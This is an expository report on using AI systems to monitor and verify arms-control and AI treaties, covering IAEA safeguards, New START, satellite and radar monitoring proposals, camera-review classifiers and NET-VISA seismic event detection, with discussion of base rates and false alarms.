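# Using AI systems to monitor and verify treaties

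## Verification of treaties and the tasks an AI system can do in it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Most experience with verification comes from nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the United States and Russia spent decades counting each other's missiles under their own treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has inspectors. Some of these inspectorates, the bodies that carry out verification, now use machine learning to process their data. Researchers have proposed larger roles for AI systems, including judging whether another state's AI models comply with an agreement on AI.

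The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party or system that checks it. Under a treaty between two nuclear powers, each state is both a prover and a verifier.

### Four steps

In outline, a state first makes a formal declaration of the sites, materials or activities that the agreement covers. Others then collect data about that state. Analysts compare the data with the declaration, and governments judge whether the state has complied. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) starts the process earlier, with the treaty's language, which defines what counts as a violation, and adds a final phase in which the states argue over compliance, respond in kind or leave the treaty.

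IAEA safeguards follow this pattern. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and accept checks on it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of past work. According to the IAEA (2025), its staff made over 3,000 inspections during 2024, spread across more than 1,300 facilities. Analysts then compare the declarations with the inspectors' findings, partly by arithmetic. In a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, the records and the measurements never agree exactly. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for", and analysts check whether measurement error can explain it.

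A state's declaration can be correct but incomplete. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how safeguards concentrated in practice on declared material in declared facilities until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program exposed the gap. A model agreement of 1997, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors more information and wider access. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 2024. For 61 others with the same agreements, it reached only the weaker conclusion that declared material did. Completeness is harder to verify than correctness, and machine search is attractive for this task because inspectors can't visit every building in a country.

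New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic offensive arms, is the bilateral example. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had no inspectorate, so each government checked the other. Both entered data in a shared database and sent notifications of changes. The Congressional Research Service counted over 1,700 notifications in the first eleven months. In the same period, the United States made 16 inspections in Russia and Russia made 17 in the United States.

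Much of the data came from national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to monitor others without entering their territory. New START barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors or using concealment to block them, though it allowed the usual covers at missile bases. The two sides used declarations and satellites together. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left its plant at Votkinsk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that this gave the United States time to direct its sensors at the shipment. The 1972 agreements on missile launchers and missile defenses had no inspections, and the two sides verified them entirely from outside each other's territory. New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

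Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who apply nuclear history to AI often mix up two models, IAEA inspections and arms control. The IAEA inspects within a state to check whether its civilian nuclear program is really civilian. Arms control operates between states, and its purpose varies with the agreement. A scheme that combines the IAEA's inspection rights with the reciprocity of arms control may be one that no government has ever accepted.

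In both models, governments take the last step. The Congressional Research Service calls it "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty language is sometimes unclear and the data always leave some doubt. The United States has traditionally asked whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, which is a much weaker standard than detecting every violation. The standard also depends on the size of the arsenal. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads matters far less than hiding a tenth of 100.

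When early steps such as declarations and site access fail, the later steps have little information to use. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran that without declarations and access to the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards untenable. All inspection work in the country stopped in February. By June the IAEA's Director General (2026) could report one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and a loss of "continuity of knowledge" about the material at the attacked sites. Better software would not have restored that knowledge, because a satellite image does not show how much uranium a container holds.

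### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can enter this process at several points, and how much depends on it varies a great deal.

The least demanding role for an AI system is sorting, in which it ranks or filters material and a person reviews what it selects. In 2021 the IAEA maintained over 1,300 surveillance cameras, and inspectors have to review what they record. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* (Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, 2022) presents AI as a way to automate routine review and support human decisions. False alarms take up reviewers' time, but misses are worse because nobody looks at what the system discards. The sections on the tools of inspectorates and on text-mining of publications, hiring and procurement deal mostly with sorting.

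A model can also produce a finding, such as that a building is an enrichment plant or that a data center ran a training job above the agreed limit. The model's output is then the evidence, and a person may sign the report without being able to redo the analysis. The sections on image recognition, electricity and heat measurements, trade and customs records, and AI agents that evaluate other AI models cover this role.

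The most ambitious proposals would have an AI system judge data that one party to a treaty will not show the other. Warhead inspections already pose this problem. Mayhew and colleagues describe an inspecting party that wants enough information to be sure that nobody has fooled its instruments, and a host that wants to reveal nothing beyond what the check requires. Engineers designed information barriers to meet both needs. These devices examine secret measurements and release only an agreed result, but no treaty has yet used one on a warhead. An AI judge would replace the device and could examine much richer material, such as the training records of a secret model, before releasing a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". Neither side could reconstruct the reasoning from the verdict, so both would need grounds to trust the judge beforehand. Two sections of this report cover designs that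 disclose only a verdict and the question of who builds the verifying model.

The section on policy proposals covers all three roles. The sections on camouflage and forged data and on past allegations matter most where an AI system's output would be the basis for an accusation.

### Detection, false alarms and the base rate

The usefulness of any detector, human or machine, depends on three quantities. The detection probability is the chance that the detector flags a real violation. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real violations. A developer can improve the first two, but the base rate doesn't depend on the detector, and usually nobody knows it.

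Reducing false alarms makes a test more likely to miss a real violation. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the test for missing material. Analysts estimate σ, the standard deviation of the measurement error, and treat a gap between the recorded and measured amounts as significant if it exceeds two or three times σ. Assuming, as the glossary does, that errors are normally distributed, a 2σ threshold gives a false alarm about 4.6% of the time when nothing is missing, and a 3σ threshold about 0.3%. If a state has removed an amount equal to 3σ, the lower threshold detects the loss 84% of the time and the higher one 50%.

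Inspectors rarely measure everything, either, so the detection probability combines the chance of picking a falsified item with the chance of recognizing it. For the picking, the IAEA uses the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D the number a cheater would have to falsify to remove the amount of concern, and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. With 100 containers and D = 5, a 90% chance of picking at least one falsified container takes 37 measurements. A 50% chance takes 13, and a 20% chance takes 5. All three percentages are standard verification levels at the agency. A 20% chance of discovery sounds feeble, but a state that plans to cheat year after year has to survive the draw each time.

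The base rate causes more trouble, and an illustrative example with invented numbers shows why. A country has 10,000 large industrial sites, and 5 of them are covert facilities that violate a treaty. A detector finds 95% of covert sites and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sites | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Ordinary sites | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |
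| All sites | about 105 | about 9,895 | 10,000 |

Of about 105 alarms, fewer than 5 are real. In general, with detection probability d, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of alarms that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b)),

which comes here to about 4.5%. A perfect detection probability would lift it only to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lift it to 32%, and cutting it to 0.01% would lift it to 83%. When violations are rare, nearly everything depends on how seldom the detector flags the innocent.

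The 105 alarms are excellent for sorting, because analysts can set aside 99% of the country and still expect to have nearly all the covert sites on their list. But they are useless as findings to put before another government, since more than 95% of the accusations would be false. A second check of the same quality, run on the 105 sites alone, would leave about 4.5 real alarms and 1 false one, but only if its errors were independent of the first detector's. They may well not be, since a factory with unusually heavy cooling could cause false alarms in both an image classifier and a heat sensor. The section on trade and customs records discusses how far separate data sources can correct each other.

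### Why a treaty is not an ordinary classification problem

A treaty verifier has almost no examples of the violations it is looking for, whereas a company building a spam filter has millions of examples of spam. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nonproliferation, arms limitation and test bans, but also found at most a few known attempts at serious violation for them to catch. The IAEA's earlier system, by contrast, repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging but thin, and it can include only violations that somebody eventually discovered.

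The small number of sites available for testing limits what any test of a model can establish. A detector with a true detection probability of only 55% would still flag all five known covert sites in a trial one time in twenty. Ordinary sites are easier to find, but a detector that raises no false alarms at 300 of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate that put about 100 innocent sites on the list above. Developers can train a model on simulated violations or on declared facilities of the same type, but neither shows how it would perform on a plant that its owner had tried to hide.

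Some owners of inspected sites try to deceive inspectors. The IAEA glossary lists methods such as removing amounts small enough to disappear in measurement error, falsifying the operator's records, and moving the same material between two plants so that inspectors count it twice. The agency responds with randomly timed visits and simultaneous inspections of linked plants. Spammers also adapt, but the owner of a spam filter can learn from thousands of visible attempts. A state may need to deceive a detector only once, with years to prepare and perhaps a copy of the model to practice on. A detection probability measured on undisguised sites is therefore best read as an upper limit on the probability of detecting disguised ones.

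The third difference is that a false accusation can do more harm than a misfiled email, because flagging a facility can lead to a demand for access to a military site or to a public dispute that neither government can easily back out of. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations that their joint commission could not resolve. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this that states should raise such doubts early and in confidence, because positions harden once a dispute is public. The stakes can be higher still. In *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the June 2025 attack on his country's safeguarded facilities had come one day after the Board adopted a resolution on Iran. The timing does not prove that the resolution led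 to the attack, but a government that connects the two will not treat an AI system's finding as a technical matter.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about AI in verification rely on very different kinds of evidence. Policy designs describe what a monitoring body would need and which powers states would have to grant it, but they cannot show that its detectors would work. Inspectorates provide valuable reports from real use, though usually about their own tools. Laboratory and field tests measure error rates, mostly for sites whose nature was already known.

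Protocol theory can be used to prove that a verdict reveals nothing else about the secret data, but the proof rests on stated assumptions that real hardware and real governments may not meet. Adversarial tests can expose weaknesses, but a failed attack doesn't rule out success by another attacker. Past allegations are the only evidence of how governments behave after a technical finding. There are few of them, and most of the findings came from human analysts, so they are more relevant to the politics of an accusation than to the accuracy of a model.

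## Proposals for AI-run monitoring of nuclear, biological and AI agreements

Proposals for using AI to verify nuclear agreements specify which silo doors should open and what a satellite should see inside. For biological weapons, there is little more than a sentence in a presidential speech. Proposals for verifying agreements on AI are technically detailed, but they rely mostly on chips, monitoring devices and people, rather than AI systems, to do the checking.

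### The end of New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, fifteen years after it took effect, and its terms allowed no further extension. Its verification had broken down much earlier. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and missile telemetry, and the United States responded in kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin refused to resume participation unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine.

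In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but he apparently never answered the offer before the treaty expired. He then called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", as quoted in CSIS's *A New Era*. He wants China to join, but Beijing was still resisting at the time of the November 2026 Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that tracks nuclear forces, estimates that the American and Russian deployed arsenals could both nearly double if each side loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, though it considers this highly unlikely.

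The years without inspections offer some evidence on how much satellites can do alone. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) concludes that remote monitoring could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection, even without Russian cooperation. In January 2025 the State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But if Russia made no large violation, American satellites had none to detect, so the assessment is weak evidence of how likely they are to detect one. The department's compliance report for 2024 also stated that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number", so American intelligence could rule out a large build-up but could not determine whether a small one had happened.

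### Cooperative technical means

Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, propose an interim agreement that relies on satellites instead of the on-site inspections Russia refuses. Each state would leave the other's satellites alone and also help them monitor its forces, an approach Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means". Their precedent is SALT II, an arms-limitation agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments observed it until 1986 and checked each other mainly with satellites and other intelligence.

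The two governments would begin by recommitting to New START's limits, resuming the exchange of data and notifications, and promising again not to interfere with each other's satellites. A joint commission would handle disputes. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal understanding, and Morić and Korda think the informal version might attract other nuclear states. They also want to use commercial satellite images, because a government can publish them as evidence of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do.

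The next step is to detect the weapons, and silos are the easiest to find. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic meters of earth, and silo construction takes place in open country with specialized equipment. In 2021 Korda and other researchers outside government found three fields in northern China with room for 320 new silos. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) explains that the researchers recognized the construction by the inflatable domes used to hide it.

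To find out whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting side would name the silo and a time window, and the host would open the door while a satellite passed overhead. The same procedure would work for the hatches of a submarine in port. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters may be too coarse for this. In one that Morić and Korda examined, five bumps inside a submarine's open tubes could be either missile canisters or protective water seals. A classified image that Trump posted in 2019 revealed that American government satellites have a resolution of 10 centimeters or finer, but a sharper image does not rule out an inflatable dummy. Morić and Korda therefore suggest that the host paint missile covers in distinctive colors, light the insides of silos, or place radar reflectors in empty silos.

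Between these openings, satellites would watch for cranes and transport vehicles. A Sandia National Laboratories report from 2000 estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a state could try to load a missile while no satellite was in view. The inspecting side would need images more often than every 12 hours to prevent this.

Warheads are harder to verify. The host would take the cover off a missile's front section so that a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. A satellite can't tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit for that missile. New START inspectors, by contrast, could use radiation detectors on an object that the host declared non-nuclear. The two sides could instead agree to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, much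 as New START counted one for each bomber.

### What AI would do in the nuclear scheme

Most of these checks need a cooperative host and a person who can interpret images. Morić and Korda propose two main tasks for AI, and the better defined one is counting bombers. Radar satellites can image an air base at night and through cloud. An algorithm would find and classify the aircraft in these images and count the bombers that the agreement covers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to the base to read a code painted on each bomber's wings or fuselage. Remote inspectors would use the codes to check whether each bomber was where its owner had declared it to be.

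The code makes the classification much less demanding. Nuclear-capable B-52s, for example, differ from the conventional version by a fin on each side of the fuselage that is about 30 centimeters long, or one pixel in a good commercial image. The optical image would correct the error if the algorithm misclassified a transport plane as a bomber, but if the algorithm missed a bomber, it might never direct the optical satellite there. Morić and Korda illustrate the method with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, but a demonstration at one base does not establish an error rate. The section on image recognition covers measured accuracy.

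The other task concerns stored warheads, including short-range weapons that New START never covered. The United States has about 200 of these short-range weapons and Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000, according to unclassified estimates that Morić and Korda cite. An algorithm would compare successive radar images of a storage site and alert inspectors to unusual activity. The technique, coherent change detection, uses the phase of the returning radar wave, which depends on the distance to the ground. If nothing has moved between two passes, the phases stay closely correlated. A truck driving over soft ground disturbs the surface and leaves a visible track in the comparison. The method revealed military vehicle tracks near Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine.

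On an ordinary military base, such a detector would flag every delivery. Morić and Korda therefore propose that large vehicles not enter or leave a storage site without notice. Any unexplained track would then be a breach, and the algorithm would not have to tell a warhead convoy from a supply truck. The host could also cover the roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them to make tracks clearer. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would force anyone removing a warhead to bring in heavy equipment. These restrictions would fall mostly on Russia, which has more of the weapons and more storage sites.

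This part of the scheme would eventually need inspectors. Morić and Korda want them to visit sites that a state has declared empty and confirm that no warheads are there before satellites take over monitoring. In July 2026, Korda wrote more cautiously that radar change detection could "theoretically" help verify future agreements.

Human analysts could probably replace AI in checking each side's list of missiles and bombers under New START's limits, though they would do it less often and at greater cost. Repeated radar comparisons at many storage sites would be harder to do by hand.

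### Objections to the nuclear scheme

Any algorithm for these tasks needs training images, which may not represent both sides' forces equally well. For example, a model trained mostly on clear images of American bombers could make more mistakes about Russian ones, and Russia would have good reason to dispute its counts. Sara Al-Sayed, an expert on machine learning and satellite data, studies how bias in training data might affect the interpretation of data on strategic weapons, according to her Union of Concerned Scientists profile.

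Suitable images can also be scarce. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed et al., 2024) describes the production of artificial images for a tabletop verification exercise. Developers could also add such images to a training set, but a model would learn from them only the features that their designers had thought to include.

The political assumptions are weaker than the technical ones. Morić and Korda argue that their agreement would not be politically difficult, because no foreign inspectors would enter a base and the host would control what it showed. But inspections may not be the main obstacle. In 2023 Russia also stopped the data exchange and the notifications, neither of which requires an inspector on its territory. The new agreement would restore both and also require the host to open silo doors on request. Two days before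 New START expired, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Ryabkov, said that talks on strategic stability would need "far-reaching shifts" in American policy toward Russia as a whole.

Morić and Korda expect that the scheme would at first be less likely than inspections to detect violations, and they accept that satellites could miss deception involving a few weapons. But they claim that a strategically meaningful build-up would remain visible. Detecting such a build-up would satisfy the traditional American standard for verification, at least while arsenals stay large. *The Aftermath*, which Korda co-wrote, still describes on-site inspections and formal data exchange as "preferable".

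Specialists seem fairly comfortable with AI in this kind of supporting role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. It lists "verification support" among the lower-risk uses of AI that governments should prioritize, and warns against letting such tools drift into more sensitive decisions. In an arms control agreement, such drift could mean that a tool introduced to count bombers is eventually used to declare violations.

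### The pledge on biological weapons

In his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on September 23, 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen after it found a possible violation.

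The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. States spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and an organization to carry them out. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch violators and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

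Biological weapons are hard for any verifier to monitor. A factory can use the same fermenter for a vaccine and for a weapon, and a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so inspectors cannot account for biological material the way the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention also provides very little official data for an AI system to use. States have agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not submit them and nobody verifies the contents.

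An AI system could still search publications and purchases for signs of a weapons program. It might produce a useful list of places to visit, but the convention gives no one the right to visit them. A government could also answer an accusation by correctly pointing out that the equipment has peaceful uses. Until states agree on access, better software would mainly improve the intelligence that individual governments already collect about each other.

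### Agreements on AI

States have even less to build on for an agreement about AI. Participants in the roundtable doubted that arrangements based on the IAEA would suit AI, partly because private companies do most AI research. The published designs focus on large-scale training and use of AI models, which require thousands of specialized chips.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a method for checking how a developer produced a model. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, and the verifier checks whether it leads to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The two sides would rerun a small section of the training in a data center that both trust. If the recomputed pieces of the weights matched the expected ones, the data center would report the match to the verifier without revealing the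 model's details.

The check compares two sets of numbers, so no AI system has to judge anything. The difficult part is convincing both sides that secrets are very unlikely to leak from the data center. This could require more secure chips, strict limits on the information that leaves the building, and staff with little outside contact. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that the method is one to six years away. They also warn that it may be impossible to know whether the transcript is the only feasible one that leads to those weights. A developer might then pass the check with a false training history.

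*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, several of which a violator would have to defeat at once. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to break them. AI could help analyze the output of the monitoring devices, but the three layers that depend on people would work without it.

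Access can also partly replace technology. Scher and Thiergart note that simpler methods could be viable sooner if governments had the political will for them. Morić and Korda take the reverse approach, using better technology to make up for access that Russia refuses.

Whether an agreement on AI needs an AI verifier depends largely on what the agreement forbids. Verifying a limit on the computing power used in training requires measurement and record-keeping. A ban on models that can help design a pathogen would require testing what each model can do, and human testers may be too slow or may learn too much about a secret model. This kind of ban is the strongest case for using evaluation agents, and for the verdict-only designs covered in a later section.

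| Proposal | Task for AI | Required access | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morić and Korda: bombers | Find, classify and count bombers in radar images, then direct optical satellites | Unobstructed satellite views and codes painted on aircraft | The algorithm rarely misses a bomber, even one that its owner tries to hide |
| Morić and Korda: silos and deployed warheads | None essential | Silo doors, hatches and missile covers opened on request | Russia and the United States would agree to this, and decoys would not defeat it |
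| Morić and Korda: stored warheads | Flag unusual activity in radar images | Prepared roads, notice of large vehicles and some initial visits | Movements of warheads leave traces that the algorithm can detect reliably |
| Trump's pledge on biological weapons | "Verification", with no task specified | None specified, and the convention provides no inspections | States would supply the data and accept the findings |
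| Scher and Thiergart: re-running part of the training | None | Training transcript, weights and a data center that both sides trust | Secrets stay inside, and a false transcript would not pass |
| Baker and colleagues: six layers | Optional help with data from monitoring devices | AI chips, data centers and staff | The devices resist tampering by a state, and the layers do not fail together |

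## What inspectorates already use, and how it performed in their own trials

Most of the proposals above depend on agreements that do not exist yet. Inspectorates under existing treaties have started with smaller jobs, mainly sorting camera footage, documents and seismic signals for people to review. Nearly all of this work concerns declared sites, or sensors the host state has accepted, so it is weak evidence of how well software would find a hidden facility. Inspectorates also publish few error rates, though the test-ban organization is the main exception.

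### Camera review at the IAEA

The IAEA's surveillance cameras run continuously so that inspectors can check what happened at a site between visits. An inspector may go through months of images to find a few events, such as a crane lifting a cask of spent fuel out of a pool. The agency's older software could flag changes in a scene, but a change can be anything from a moving cask to a worker walking past. In *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection*, Cui, Gastelum and colleagues describe a workflow that still relied heavily on inspectors looking through the images themselves.

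The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, began by replacing their program for reviewing surveillance footage. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that plays synchronized footage from several cameras, so that a reviewer can follow an object from one area to the next. Its developers designed it so that machine-learning modules could be added.

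One of these modules looks for spent-fuel casks at CANDU plants, which use a Canadian reactor design. The cameras send images to dedicated servers, where neural networks search for casks moving from the fuel ponds to dry storage. The review program then flags these events and can list them in a draft report, and an inspector examines and interprets each one. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that the networks were far more accurate in tests than the usual motion detection, although that is a weak baseline because motion detection cannot tell a cask from a forklift.

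*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports that in an earlier IAEA trial, a model trained on about 1,900 images reached a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 random test images. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision combines the two over all possible alarm thresholds. An inspector uses one threshold and needs to know how many casks the model misses there, which can't be calculated from the 92.9%. The random test images may also closely resemble the training images, in which case the model could do worse at a new plant.

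By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized this kind of software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The report puts the availability of the agency's cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring equipment above 99.9%. For the review software, it mentions only "a substantial reduction" in inspectors' time. The agency presumably had to measure how often the software missed things before authorizing it, but outsiders can't judge the software without those figures.

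### A classifier for every camera

The cask detector suits a group of similar plants. Elsewhere, the relevant objects and activities vary so much between facilities that a general model is hard to build, and inspectors have little time to label training images. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for dealing with these problems, the Next Generation Model Trainer. Its developers come from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Euratom and the IAEA.

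The tool starts with a large vision model already trained to represent images as lists of numbers. For each camera and area of interest, it adds a small classifier that uses those numbers to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cask is in the doorway. An inspector trains the classifier by labeling images, and two methods reduce the time this takes. With active learning, the program selects which images the inspector labels, typically those where the classifier is least confident. With label propagation, it copies a label to similar images, so one label may cover a whole series of frames, though this can also spread an inspector's mistake.

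The team ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) gives the example of a six-month period in which the tool cut the events needing manual review from 700 to 11, or by 98%. The center claims the tool still catches everything that matters, but gives no miss rate.

Eleven events would be too few to establish how reliably the classifier catches relevant events. Even if all 11 were relevant and inspectors found nothing relevant in the 689 it discarded, a classifier that catches only 76% of relevant events would achieve the same result about one time in twenty. Euratom inspectors are now rolling the tool out in installations across the EU, and results from many cameras would narrow the uncertainty. But inspectors would have to keep checking some of the discarded events, and the savings depend on skipping those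 checks. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, if the classifier had wrongly discarded 5 of the 689 events, inspectors would need to recheck 90 of them for a 50% chance of finding at least one of the 5.

The shortage of known violations also limits the training images. A classifier trained only on routine cask movements could miss a diversion that used a different container or route. The IAEA plans to add the European tool to its review program to complement its own object detection. Using both may help if they make different mistakes.

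A newer approach lets inspectors search images by describing what to look for. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) uses multimodal foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that handle both images and text. Such a model can place a picture and a matching description close together in the same numerical space. An inspector could type "a truck next to the storage hall" and get the closest matching images without first training a classifier.

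The team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, tried its toolkit at a training exercise, processing the images overnight and presenting the detected objects on the last day. Participants liked the text prompts. This is encouraging evidence of speed and ease of use, but not of accuracy, because ten good search results don't show how many other relevant images the search missed. The inspector also still has to think of the right thing to search for.

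### Sorting open sources

Cameras cover only the places where the IAEA has installed them, so its analysts also look for undeclared activities in scientific publications, news, trade data and commercial satellite images. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes how the agency's Open-Source Information System continuously collects material from the web, which analysts then review, tag and annotate.

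The agency has built prototypes of two additions to this system. One ranks new documents by predicted relevance, and the other sorts documents by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern, such as enrichment or reprocessing. By 2025 the IAEA was reporting progress in using machine learning to collect and process information. It said its new tools for prioritizing open sources had improved efficiency and effectiveness, but it did not give figures. An analyst still validates each item.

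Analysts may never read the documents that the software ranks low. Keyword search, the existing method, has the same weakness because it finds only documents that contain the chosen words. A fair trial would therefore compare the two methods on the same documents and have analysts read a random sample of what each one left out.

Satellite images add to the agency's workload. It acquired 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, as Parada and colleagues show. The agency also uses AI for more clerical work. Software helps process declarations that arrive on paper, and a chatbot built on a language model gives staff administrative support without connecting to outside servers. The section on text-mining covers language models for nuclear texts, and the section on past allegations covers the dispute over Palantir software at the IAEA.

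### What the IAEA rules out

In January 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department invited 30 outside experts to a workshop on AI. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, says AI helps to prioritize open-source information and review footage, but "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". A language model could easily write such a recommendation, so the statement is best read as a rule about who may make one.

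Some of the reasons are technical. The workshop report treats hallucinations (plausible but false answers) as inevitable in current generative AI. It also warns that AI models confuse correlation with causation and that people cannot always explain their outputs. It suggests smaller, more transparent models for finding and classifying text, and internal benchmarks for satellite image analysis under the conditions the agency faces. The benchmarks matter because a model's score on ordinary satellite images could be a poor guide to its performance on nuclear sites.

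Technical judgments from early 2025 may soon be out of date, but accuracy is not the only reason to keep people in charge of conclusions. A state that disputes a conclusion will want to question someone who can explain it, so that person has to do more than approve the software's output. An inspector who receives a draft report with the events already listed can agree with it in seconds, but has to go back to the footage to disagree.

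### How NET-VISA finds seismic events

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its preparatory organization, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves, underwater sound and infrasound (sound too low for people to hear). Its International Data Centre in Vienna turns the recordings into a list of events for the signatory states. Software drafts the list, analysts correct it, and the states judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

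The hardest part of the draft is deciding which signals belong together. A station records the time, direction and strength of each signal it detects, called an arrival. One earthquake can cause arrivals at dozens of stations, and these mix with arrivals from other earthquakes, later waves from the same event and local noise. The older program, Global Association, divides the Earth's surface into a grid and looks for combinations of arrivals that would fit an event at each point. It then sorts out the overlapping candidates, using many settings that are difficult to tune.

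NET-VISA, which began as a research project in 2009, uses a probabilistic model of how events produce arrivals. For a possible event with a given place, depth, time and magnitude, the model estimates the chance that each station would detect it. It also describes how far the measured time, direction and strength usually stray from their expected values, and how often stations register false arrivals. Bayes' rule combines all this:

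P(events | arrivals) ∝ P(events) × P(arrivals | events).

The first factor on the right is the prior, which reflects how often earthquakes occur in each region. The second measures how well a proposed set of events explains what the stations recorded. NET-VISA searches for the set with the highest product in four steps, some of which it repeats:

1. It treats each arrival as the first wave from some event and proposes events that could have caused it.
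2. It assigns arrivals to the proposed events, or moves them from one event to another.
3. It tries 100 random changes to an event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best version.
4. It deletes events that explain the arrivals no better than noise would.

The model learns most of its seismic error patterns from the analysts' corrected lists. The version that entered operation updated these patterns weekly, using the previous 60 days of data. The developers chose this period using a cost function that explicitly counted one missed event as heavily as ten false ones.

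A prior based on past earthquakes could make the program less likely to report an explosion in a region with few earthquakes. To prevent this, the developers gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. North Korea's 2013 test received an event score of 821.5, including −12.7 for its location. Location scores for all events in that year's data ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. The location score could therefore hardly have made the program miss that test, though it would matter more for a small explosion that only a few stations detected.

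### Missed and false events in test-ban monitoring

In their original tests, Arora, Russell and Sudderth found that NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use. The data center later compared both programs with its analysts' reviewed bulletin in regular operation, from July 2018 to July 2019:

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bulletin events that the program missed | 30.25% | 13.64% |
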